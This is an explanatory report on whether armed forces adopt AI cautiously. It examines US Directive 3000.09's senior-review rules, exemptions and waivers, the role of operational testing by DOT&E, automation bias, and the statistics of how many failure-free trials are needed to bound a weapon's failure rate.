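# Whether Military Hierarchy, Doctrine and Testing Make Armed Forces Cautious Adopters of AI

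## The claim of military caution and the ways to test it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, in software that helps commanders choose targets and plan operations, and in ordinary office work. Some of this is decades old. Michael Horowitz told Schneider in an early 2026 interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have fielded weapons that can attack targets by algorithm since the early 1980s. Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who oversaw the office that rewrote US policy on such weapons at the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War by the government since 2025). Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, has spread more recently.

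People who study armed forces disagree about how carefully they adopt AI. Some argue that they adopt it more safely than most institutions do, because a weapon must pass review by senior officials, testers and lawyers before anyone may fire it, and because troops fire it under orders. Others argue that armed forces have repeatedly fielded immature systems and relaxed their own rules under pressure. The disagreement bears on current policy. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump traced public trust in the US military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" and ordered agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which requires judging what each barrier does.

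### The claim and its parts

The strongest version of the claim rests on self-interest. "Nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries," Horowitz told Schneider, because the lives of commanders and operators depend on these systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) extends the argument to nuclear forces. A system with large safety flaws by definition does not work well, and militaries like to keep full control of their weapons, especially those that can cause mass destruction. They have little reason to hand a decision to software they cannot check.

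Armed forces have built five safeguards around that motive. Senior officials approve weapons, and testers try them out under formal procedures. Users are trained and answer to a chain of command, unlike most people who use a commercial chatbot. Nuclear weapons have their own safety rules. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, against whom and with what approval troops may use force, limit how weapons are used once troops have them. The motive or any of the safeguards can fail while the others hold, so a single verdict on "the military" is likely to mislead.

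The motive also applies less to sparing civilians. A commander wants a weapon that hits the enemy and spares friendly troops, and may well want it to spare civilians too, but failing to spare them does not put the commander's own life at risk. Distance from the front also weakens the motive. Horowitz worries most about senior leaders who trust AI tools too much, because the procedures, training and incentives that bind troops in the field do not necessarily bind those leaders.

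Like Horowitz, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was confident in military safeguards. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, part of its 2021 final report, it judged existing Pentagon procedures "capable of ensuring" that the United States would field safe and reliable AI weapons. By contrast, Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, grants that militaries have strong reasons to want robust systems but concludes that their sluggish bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding". Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces military accidents to software design choices by procurement officials and contractors, sometimes made decades before a disciplined crew uses the system. The AI Now Institute, in *Safety and War*, sees no evidence that military AI meets even rudimentary principles of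 safety engineering, and argues for a moratorium.

The camps disagree less about testing than these summaries suggest. In a passage that Scharre quotes, the commission concluded that the methods for testing older systems are not sufficient for AI and that "an entirely new type" of testing will be needed. So the commission's confidence was at least partly in what the procedures could become.

### Weapons that act and software that advises

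Much of the dispute depends on which systems people mean. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, is autonomous when its operator switches on the algorithm that shoots down incoming missiles. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a radar the pilot has chosen is semi-autonomous, even though nobody supervises it after launch. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions that a person may accept or reject. The most commonly cited American example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines classified and open sources for commanders.

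The first two categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt down the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets in any useful sense.

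The boundary between weapons and advice matters more for the claim of caution, though. The special rules on autonomy developed around weapons, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they do not apply to other systems. On a plain reading, the rules therefore do not cover a dashboard that only makes recommendations. Yet *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent issue is the movement of modern AI into this wider range of military uses, not autonomy as such.

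### From requirement to use

Suppose an army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a tank and then dives into it. Officials first write a requirement, which sets out what the weapon must do, at what range and against which targets. At this stage nobody has tested the weapon and no operator has seen it, yet Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. If the requirement assumes open desert and the army later fights in a city, good engineering will not fix the problem.

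Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, senior officials must approve a covered autonomous weapon before formal development starts. A contractor then usually writes the software. Much military software still follows the waterfall model, in which the team specifies the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and deploys the software, finishing each step before starting the next. Soldiers get to comment near the end, when a basic change to the design is slow and expensive.

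Engineers then check whether the parts meet their specifications, and later, in operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. For an autonomous weapon, the standard is demanding on paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, the weapon has to work against an enemy who takes countermeasures, and it has to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or get the operator's input. If machine learning changes how the system behaves, it has to be tested again.

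Before the drone is fielded, lawyers review whether troops could use it within the law of war, and senior officials give their second approval. The army then issues the drone to units and trains them on it. As a safeguard, operators are supposed to learn from training and from doctrine (the written guidance on how a force fights) what the drone's image-recognition software can and cannot tell apart. They are also supposed to have a screen they can read under stress.

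The last stage is use under orders, when a commander who launches the drone has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and follow the rules of engagement. Horowitz told Schneider that this law and policy on the use of force is what keeps people involved in battlefield decisions, whereas Directive 3000.09 governs how weapons come into service. Nuclear weapons have a separate set of rules and devices, called nuclear surety, that keeps them safe, secure and under authorized control for as long as they exist.

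Real adoption does not always follow this order. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* also describes "shadow" use, in which personnel adopt tools without formal approval, and updates that units receive mid-campaign. India fielded Akashteer, an AI air-defense network, in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures for using it. A safeguard applied only at one fixed stage does not cover systems that bypass that stage.

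### Three things that people call caution

Writers on military culture shift between three meanings of caution, though a force can easily show one without the others. Late adoption means taking up a technology years after others have. Evidence-led adoption means fielding a system only once the force has good grounds to think it safe. Restraint in use means that troops don't use everything a system can do, even though they already have it.

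The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first conception to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top acquisition official, later called that decision "acquisition malpractice". Scharre concludes more generally that a force can move slowly through some stages of adoption and take shortcuts in others. The shortcuts matter more for safety than when adoption starts.

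Restraint can also exist without much public evidence of safety. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on whether to attack. If the account is accurate, that is real restraint, but outsiders cannot judge from it how well the drone performed in tests. A commander could also lift the restraint by order, without anyone altering the drone.

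Thorough testing of a weapon does not establish that it will be used with restraint. The radar-homing missile is mature and fairly dependable, but it will fly into a radar on the roof of a school if a pilot launches it at one.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Several of the safeguards rely on a person to review what the machine proposes and decide. Psychologists have described two ways that person can fail. One is automation bias, which is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task, some with an automated aid that was very but not perfectly reliable. The people without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it did not point out, and they followed its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other, fully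 valid indicators.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice that one had good reason to follow. Horowitz writes of a "trust gap" and reports survey research in which soldiers calling for air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. (This is a close relative of algorithm aversion and not a pure case, since the soldiers were choosing between aircraft and not weighing advice.)

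Both errors make the evidence on caution harder to interpret. An officer may approve every recommendation without scrutiny, so having a human in the process is weak evidence of caution. Aversion looks like prudence to outsiders but may not be. If watch officers habitually ignored software that could have exposed a false missile warning, their distrust would make an accident more likely. Horowitz allows, however, that a little excess distrust may be a useful hedge in missile warning, where believing a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

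### What would count as evidence

Written rules show what officials intended, but the claim gains real support only when a safeguard changes what happens: officials reject or delay a weapon on safety grounds, testers find a fault and the program stops to repair it, or a commander in combat follows an approval rule despite the delay. Wartime cases should count most, because militaries can keep nearly any check in place when they are not in a hurry. Horowitz offers one observation of the right kind, that fear of being unable to fully validate AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to the US military's adoption of it.

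Waivers, which are official decisions to set aside a requirement in a particular case, count against the claim, as do tests that managers skip to meet a deadline. Scharre uses the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, and in April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

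Known faults left unfixed are perhaps the most damaging evidence, because the military cannot blame them on ignorance. In 1991 a Patriot air-defense system failed to stop a missile that struck a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Ding recounts that specialists already knew about the timing error responsible and had developed a software patch, but did not prioritize it because they doubted that operators would run the computer long enough without a restart for the error to matter.

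Much of the other evidence is ambiguous. A delay might reflect a safety concern, a budget dispute or a shortage of programmers, so it is useful as evidence only if the reason is known. Accidents are also hard to interpret. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. Accidents of every kind, including those in Iraq and Afghanistan, made up nearly 32 percent of deaths in the force over those years, and militaries do not expect most operations to be accident-free. One more crash is therefore weak evidence unless it is known whether somebody skipped a check that would have prevented it.

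The comparative half of the claim, that armed forces adopt AI more safely than other institutions, is even harder to test. Testing it requires civilian cases of similar difficulty and danger, and hardly anyone has assembled them. Scharre suggests that companies working on self-driving cars and airline autopilots may have had accidents because of the same competitive pressures, which would make military and civilian adopters look fairly similar.

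### Why the record is mostly American

The United States publishes more than other military powers do, including its policy on autonomous weapons, audits of its weapons programs and many of its accident investigations. Outsiders can therefore see American failures of a kind that other governments can hide, and American rules whose foreign equivalents, if they exist, are not public. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence found "little evidence" that competitors of the United States had equally rigorous procedures. The finding may well be correct, but outsiders would also see little evidence if a government had strict procedures and kept them secret.

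The American record may make militaries in general look more careful than they are. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. The AI Now Institute points out that no evaluations are public for Lavender and Gospel, AI systems that select targets and that Israel's army has used in Gaza. Secrecy leaves gaps in the American record too. Just Security found no reports of the United States deploying fully autonomous offensive weapons, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not.

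The other limit is age, because the best-documented failures involve older software with fixed rules and narrow tasks. Americans for Responsible Innovation regards the present spread of AI as a categorically new phase. Ding replies, in effect, that AI will still reach the troops as software, so past accidents are still the place to start. That seems right for lessons about contractors, deadlines and ignored operators. It is much less clear for failure rates, because a commander's staff may use a language model for hundreds of tasks, while a missile battery from 1991 had only one.

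## Senior approval of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for the first safeguard, approval by senior officials. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the latest known published version.

Most of the directive applies to any weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. The armed services have to test these weapons realistically, give them controls that a trained operator can understand, and have lawyers review them. Only some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding.

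### Which weapons need approval

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless one of these exemptions applies:

- It is really a semi-autonomous weapon, with no mode in which the service intends it to work autonomously.
- It defends a base with people on it, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. An operator has to supervise it, and its targets have to be materiel (roughly, equipment as opposed to people).
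- It defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and against materiel.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer does.

"Supervised" means that an operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

A weapon exempt from senior review must still pass testing and legal review. The directive does not cover some systems at all, including cyber tools, mines, unarmed drones and anything that is not a weapon.

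An approval covers only the weapon that the officials considered. If the developer substantially changes the algorithms, or the service wants to use the weapon in different surroundings or against different targets, the weapon needs both approvals again. The directive does not specify how much change is substantial. It also relies on each service to recognize when its own weapon needs review and submit it. A working group of Pentagon officials advises on this only when a service asks. A service that claims an exemption must document its decision, so there is at least a record to check later.

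Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive also exempts the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Even the most advanced programs were still in that phase at the time, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a planned uncrewed combat plane. A program needs its first approval before formal development begins and its second before fielding, however the service bought the weapon. A prototype that troops take to war counts as fielded, and so does a weapon bought through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route that skips much of the normal process.

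### Who signs, and what they check

Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. It needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three officials can stop the weapon at either stage.

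Two of the three reviewers are civilian political appointees, so this safeguard is only partly a product of military hierarchy. The reviewers are not independent of the effort to build the weapons either, because the under secretary for research also oversees the Pentagon's research priorities for autonomy. The working group that supports them includes lawyers and testers, which helps, but all its members work for the government or serve in the armed forces.

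The first review may take place before the weapon is finished, so the officials check the design and the plans. They must verify that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and that its design and the way troops will use it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the service has a plan for realistic testing and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

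For the second review, the service must have results showing that operators can exercise judgment with the controls and training they will actually have. Tests must have assessed how reliably the weapon works under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, use or data that could make it fail.

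This is a demanding list, and a service that followed it honestly would catch many of the faults that appear in military accident reports. But it contains no numbers, so reviewers must decide what "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and an "acceptable" risk of unintended attacks mean in each case. The directive also states that minimizing failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". That is reasonable, because a ship under attack needs weapons that fire. Under this wording, though, two groups of officials could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions without either breaking the rules.

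For weapons that use AI, the reviewers also have to check consistency with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its plan for putting them into practice. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office responsible for that work had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered an October report by the same auditors and wrote that officials themselves say AI weapons and other projects do not always follow the guidelines closely. These findings suggest that this check gets less expert attention than the directive assumes, though neither shows that anyone skipped a senior review.

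The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask for a waiver, which can cover either review or both, as Breaking Defense noted. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers.

The waiver removes only the requirement for senior approval and the list of things the officials have to verify. The directive's separate rules on testing and human judgment still apply, so a weapon fielded under a waiver should still have been tested. But no senior official outside the service will have had the duty to review the results and the power to reject the weapon. That matters most in wartime, when a service under pressure is most likely to accept incomplete testing.

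### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known phrase requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every shot, though many people read it that way. The directive sets out how autonomous weapons can be approved, and a weapon that needed a person's approval for every shot would not be autonomous.

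Commanders can exercise judgment when they activate a weapon, before it selects a target. A commander who switches on a ship's defensive gun has decided that an attack is likely and that no friendly aircraft are nearby. Sending a drone to hunt tanks in one valley for half an hour also involves choosing the place, the time and the kind of target. The reviewers must ask whether the weapon's design allows such decisions when troops plan and carry out an attack.

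*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS article, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". "In the loop" usually means that the machine waits for a person's approval before it attacks, which the directive does not require. The official may have meant only that somebody authorizes the launch, or may have been describing a practice that is stricter than the written rule. The Pentagon could drop such a practice without changing the directive.

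The directive never defines "appropriate". Leaving the term open is reasonable because nobody can approve each shot against a dozen incoming missiles, while there may be plenty of time to seek approval when a drone is circling over a town. But officials can fit the term to almost any arrangement, which makes violations hard to identify. The more concrete rules probably constrain designers more, especially the limits on the time and area of an attack, which engineers can test for.

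### Three systems on the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. The first question is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon, or whether the service intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. The next three cover the other exemptions in turn. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials for review.

The Phalanx, a warship gun, is autonomous once a sailor switches it on. If the Navy wanted a new version and no earlier approval covered it, the answer to the first question would be no. But the gun defends a crewed ship against fast attacks, it fires at missiles, and a sailor can stop it, so it would be exempt under the second question. The Navy could then develop and field it under the ordinary rules for buying weapons. If the gun were mounted on an uncrewed vessel, it would be exempt under the third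 question instead. If the Navy wanted the gun to fire at people, no exemption would apply.

The exemption makes sense in that navies have decades of experience with such guns and crews have only seconds to react, but long experience does not make a weapon safe. The same exemption seems to cover a supervised Patriot battery guarding a base, like the one that failed at Dhahran in 1991.

A loitering munition that attacks any tank it finds is autonomous under the directive. Its operator has chosen a type of target, but the directive says that a general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group". The munition also attacks instead of defending and uses lethal force, so the answer to all four questions is "no" and it needs both reviews. The officials would want to know what it does when its time runs out and how it avoids mistaking a tractor for a tank.

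If the operator has to confirm each tank before the drone dives, the weapon is semi-autonomous and is exempt from the review at the flowchart's first question, although the airframe and image-recognition software may be identical. A weapon with both modes needs the review. The difficult case is a drone that could attack by itself but whose buyer says it will never use it that way. Anduril's Altius might be an example, because the company advertises capabilities that differ from how it says operators use the drone. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what the system can do, but the exemption depends on how the service intends to use it. The directive addresses this problem by forbidding commanders to switch to autonomous use later without approval, but once the drones are in the field, enforcement may depend entirely on the commanders themselves.

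The third system is software that ranks possible targets for an officer, who decides which ones to strike. It does not need senior approval, because the flowchart starts with a proposed weapon and, on a plain reading, software that only makes recommendations is not a weapon. If engineers built the same ranking function into a tank's fire-control computer, it would be part of a weapon but still would not need senior approval. The directive lists prioritizing targets and "cuing potential targets to operators" among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, as long as a person selects the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt.

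### Whether targeting software should count as a weapon

Critics see the treatment of the third system as a serious gap, because software that only makes recommendations can shape far more attacks than any single drone. NOTUS writes that AI systems such as Anthropic's Claude help troops identify likely targets, and that Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. That account does not establish that software proposed the school as a target. But stale data is the kind of problem the senior review is meant to catch, because reviewers must verify that somebody is monitoring changes in a weapon's data. The directive requires no such check for software that only makes recommendations.

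A person still decides, and the law of war and the rules of engagement bind that person whatever the software suggests. But the strength of this safeguard depends on how much attention the person can give each recommendation. An officer who has a day to examine one target can check it far more carefully than an officer with hundreds to get through before morning.

Just Security acknowledges disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, but argues that the directive needs tighter definitions, not a "wholesale overhaul". This seems right for some problem cases, such as the drone swarm and the scattered tanks. The directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group, and a sentence or two could settle whether the tanks still count as one group after they scatter.

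Tighter definitions would have less effect on targeting software. If the Pentagon classified ranking software as a weapon, the rules on testing, training and clear controls would apply to it, which would be a real gain. But the software would presumably count as semi-autonomous, because a person still picks the targets, so it would remain exempt from senior review unless the Pentagon also narrowed the exemption. It is not clear that it should, because three of its busiest officials cannot approve every update to a program that changes weekly, and the testing rules may matter more here than senior approval.

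The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered a separate policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. That policy could also cover some of the software that the directive leaves out.

### How many weapons officials have reviewed

The best evidence that this safeguard works would be a record of weapons that officials refused or sent back for more work. The Pentagon publishes no such record. It also gives no count of weapons reviewed, approved, refused or granted waivers, and the directive does not require one.

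Without the numbers, outsiders can conclude very little either way. If officials have never refused a weapon, they might be approving everything that reaches them, or the services might be fixing or abandoning weak proposals before submitting them, as they often would if they took the review seriously. If only a handful of weapons have ever reached the officials, the rules might have discouraged the services, developers might have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions, or most programs might still have been experiments, as Breaking Defense reported in 2023.

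So critics cannot infer from the lack of known refusals that the review is a formality. But this lack of evidence is probably a bigger problem for those who argue that militaries are cautious, because they cite the review as a reason for confidence. They can currently show that the Pentagon has a sensible procedure, but not that the procedure has ever changed what the Pentagon fielded.

Even a published count of approvals and refusals would be hard to interpret without knowing whether the services had submitted every weapon that qualified. A record of ten approvals and no refusals would omit most of the qualifying weapons if the services had wrongly treated thirty others as exempt. The reasons for each decision would be more informative than the total.

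Members of Congress may see more than the public does. A legislative provision summarized by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, calls for the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days whenever it issues a waiver under the directive. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's duration. This would fill one of the gaps in the directive's text, although the provision allows a classified annex.

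### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted when the 2012 directive came out that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had just urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". Pentagon officials have said that the directive prohibits no weapon, and its text names no forbidden type. Even an autonomous weapon that targets people can go ahead if senior officials approve it and lawyers find it lawful.

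The 2023 revision kept that approach. According to Inside Defense, Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and described the edits as fairly minor clarifications. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official account, listed advances in technology and changes in the security environment and the department's structure among the reasons for the update. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* also mentions a bureaucratic reason, internal rules that require the Pentagon to reissue its directives from time to time.

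Some of the edits still matter. The Pentagon created the working group that supports the senior officials, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. It also added to the directive the ethical principles for AI that it had adopted in 2020. The 2012 text exempted the defense of crewed platforms and installations, and the new one also exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. That is a modest loosening, but armed forces are buying uncrewed vehicles in growing numbers.

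Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, agreed that the revision did not radically change the policy. It accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having processes for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The disagreement is mostly about whether some weapons should be banned. A better review process would not satisfy the critics, because they object to some of the weapons it could approve.

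### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House memorandum NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which calls for faster deployment as well as reliable and controllable systems. The memorandum does not specify which of these goals takes priority when they conflict, or whether the senior review counts as an unnecessary barrier.

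The deadline was September 3. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays *Washington Post* reporting. No report of its publication has appeared since. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a text without releasing it. The memorandum also separately ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters. Nobody outside the government can yet tell whether the exemptions, the reviews or the waiver will change.

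A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in allied countries. He also raised a less familiar worry, that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. He asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire that starts with a recommendation from targeting software.

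Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first and because his team had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. The first reason repeats the self-interest argument, which is stronger for some parts of the directive than for others. A service has good reason to want a drone that hits the right tank, but less reason to want three officials outside the service deciding when the drone is ready.

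The American position at United Nations talks in Geneva in September is one hint of what the government might want to loosen. Tan reports that American and Russian diplomats got several safety clauses removed from a draft text. One would have required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and another would have required a person to review targets identified by AI before a strike. Several of the clauses resembled provisions of the 2023 directive. This is weak evidence about the revision, since governments often refuse to promise other countries what they already require of themselves.

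Congress could take part of the decision away from the Pentagon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June and that would write the existing review process into law. The bill would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses, which might eventually provide some of the missing evidence on how well the reviews work. The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

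## Test and evaluation, and what it can show about AI

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon rely on other people's test results, so their review can be only as good as the tests. Targeting software does not need senior approval, so testing may be the main check before troops use it. Testing is also easier for outsiders to judge than the approval process, because a Pentagon office has published yearly findings on testing for decades.

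### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers do most of the developmental testing. They check whether a drone's camera can pick out a tank at the specified distance, how long the battery lasts and whether the software crashes, then fix what fails and test again. In operational testing, troops with roughly the training and equipment they would have in war use the weapon against a mock enemy. A drone can pass every engineering test and still fail here, for example because a tired soldier cannot tell from the screen which vehicle it has chosen.

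According to the National Academies, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress. The deputy secretary of defense then told the services to assign operational testing to commands independent of the developers and the eventual users. Each command still answered to the chief of its own service, who often had reasons to want the weapon.

Congress went further in 1983 and created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees operational testing from outside the services. CBS News reports in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* that lawmakers believed nobody was giving them or the Pentagon a clear view of how the most expensive weapons performed. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, gives the earlier example of the M16 rifle, which troops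 received without adequate testing and which failed in combat.

The services' test agencies still run the trials. DOT&E approves their plans for major programs, analyzes the results and writes its own evaluation.

### What DOT&E can stop

Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars a major weapons program from going beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches, until it has finished initial operational testing. That testing cannot begin until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) has approved the plan and its funding in writing. After the tests, the director reports an opinion on whether they were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same report as the defense secretary, who may attach comments but cannot edit it. The Pentagon cannot make its final decision on full production until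 the congressional committees have the report.

The law also bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to conduct operational tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat. A study based only on simulation or design documents does not count as an operational test. Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs*, requires realistic tests of how well a weapon survives attack.

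The law requires DOT&E to report on a weapon before it enters full production, but the office cannot block production. Once the congressional committees have the report, the defense secretary can order full production even if the report finds that the weapon does not work. CBS News therefore overstates the office's power when it writes that no weapon can enter full production without DOT&E's "signoff".

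The director's real veto is over test plans. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader test strategies, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It turned down one of each because the programs had not set aside enough resources to check that their simulations were accurate. Refusals were rare, though DOT&E often attached conditions to its approvals. This is still better evidence than we have for the senior review of autonomous weapons, which has no publicly known refusals.

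The law also lets the Pentagon send a weapon into operational use before the final production decision, in which case the director only has to report "as soon as practicable" afterwards. This makes sense when troops urgently need a weapon, but they may be using it before anyone independent has evaluated it. In 10 of the 28 system evaluations that DOT&E published for fiscal 2025, early fielding and early tests had not produced enough data for a full assessment.

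The production rule applies only to major programs, which are mostly the expensive ones, so a targeting program that runs on existing computers may cost too little to qualify. DOT&E can add smaller programs to its oversight list if they provide a critical capability or interest Congress, but the law does not require it to.

### What the testers have been finding

DOT&E sometimes finds fault with the services' testing. For fiscal 2025, it assessed the testing of 26 systems and judged it adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. Its reasons included systems that were fielded early without operational testing and test versions that did not represent the ones troops received.

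DOT&E rated the weapons lower than the tests. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, it found 4 effective (36 percent), compared with 53 percent over the previous nine years. It found 3 of 13 suitable (23 percent), compared with 48 percent before. Suitability includes reliability, safety and training. The drop in effectiveness may well be chance, because if the true rate were still 53 percent, 4 or fewer successes in 11 would occur about one time in five.

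These results are good evidence that independent testers find and report faults, but weaker evidence that the services are cautious. Their caution depends on how they responded to the reports. DOT&E commonly recommends repairs before fielding, but the totals do not include how often a service delayed a weapon to make them.

A separate Government Accountability Office (GAO) review notes that weapons programs have attributed delays partly to problems found in testing. If a problem was real, testing was supposed to delay the system, though officials who want faster fielding could still cite the delay as an argument against testing.

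### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a drone's software has some unknown probability *p* of choosing a wrong target each time troops use it, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, testers want to know how high *p* could be without making that run implausibly lucky. The usual convention is to find the *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

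(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* unless the number of trials, *n*, is very small.

| Trials with no failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1 in 7 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 1 in 34 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1 in 100 |
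| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

A drone that completes 100 trials without a failure may be nearly perfect, but the trials alone cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 34. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often the drone fails. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if the drone never fails and about 4,700 if it fails once.

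Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often troops use the system. It would be excellent for a missile that a ship fires twice in its life, but software that proposes 1,000 targets a day would make about one bad proposal every day.

No service fires 3,000 expensive missiles to test them, so militaries have never relied on counting successes alone. Engineers know the physics of a rocket motor and can test its parts separately. They can also fire a few live shots under the most informative conditions, check a simulation against those shots, and use it to cover the remaining conditions. DOT&E's report recommends this kind of experimental design. These methods all depend on good reasons to think that the weapon will behave between the tested conditions much as it did under them.

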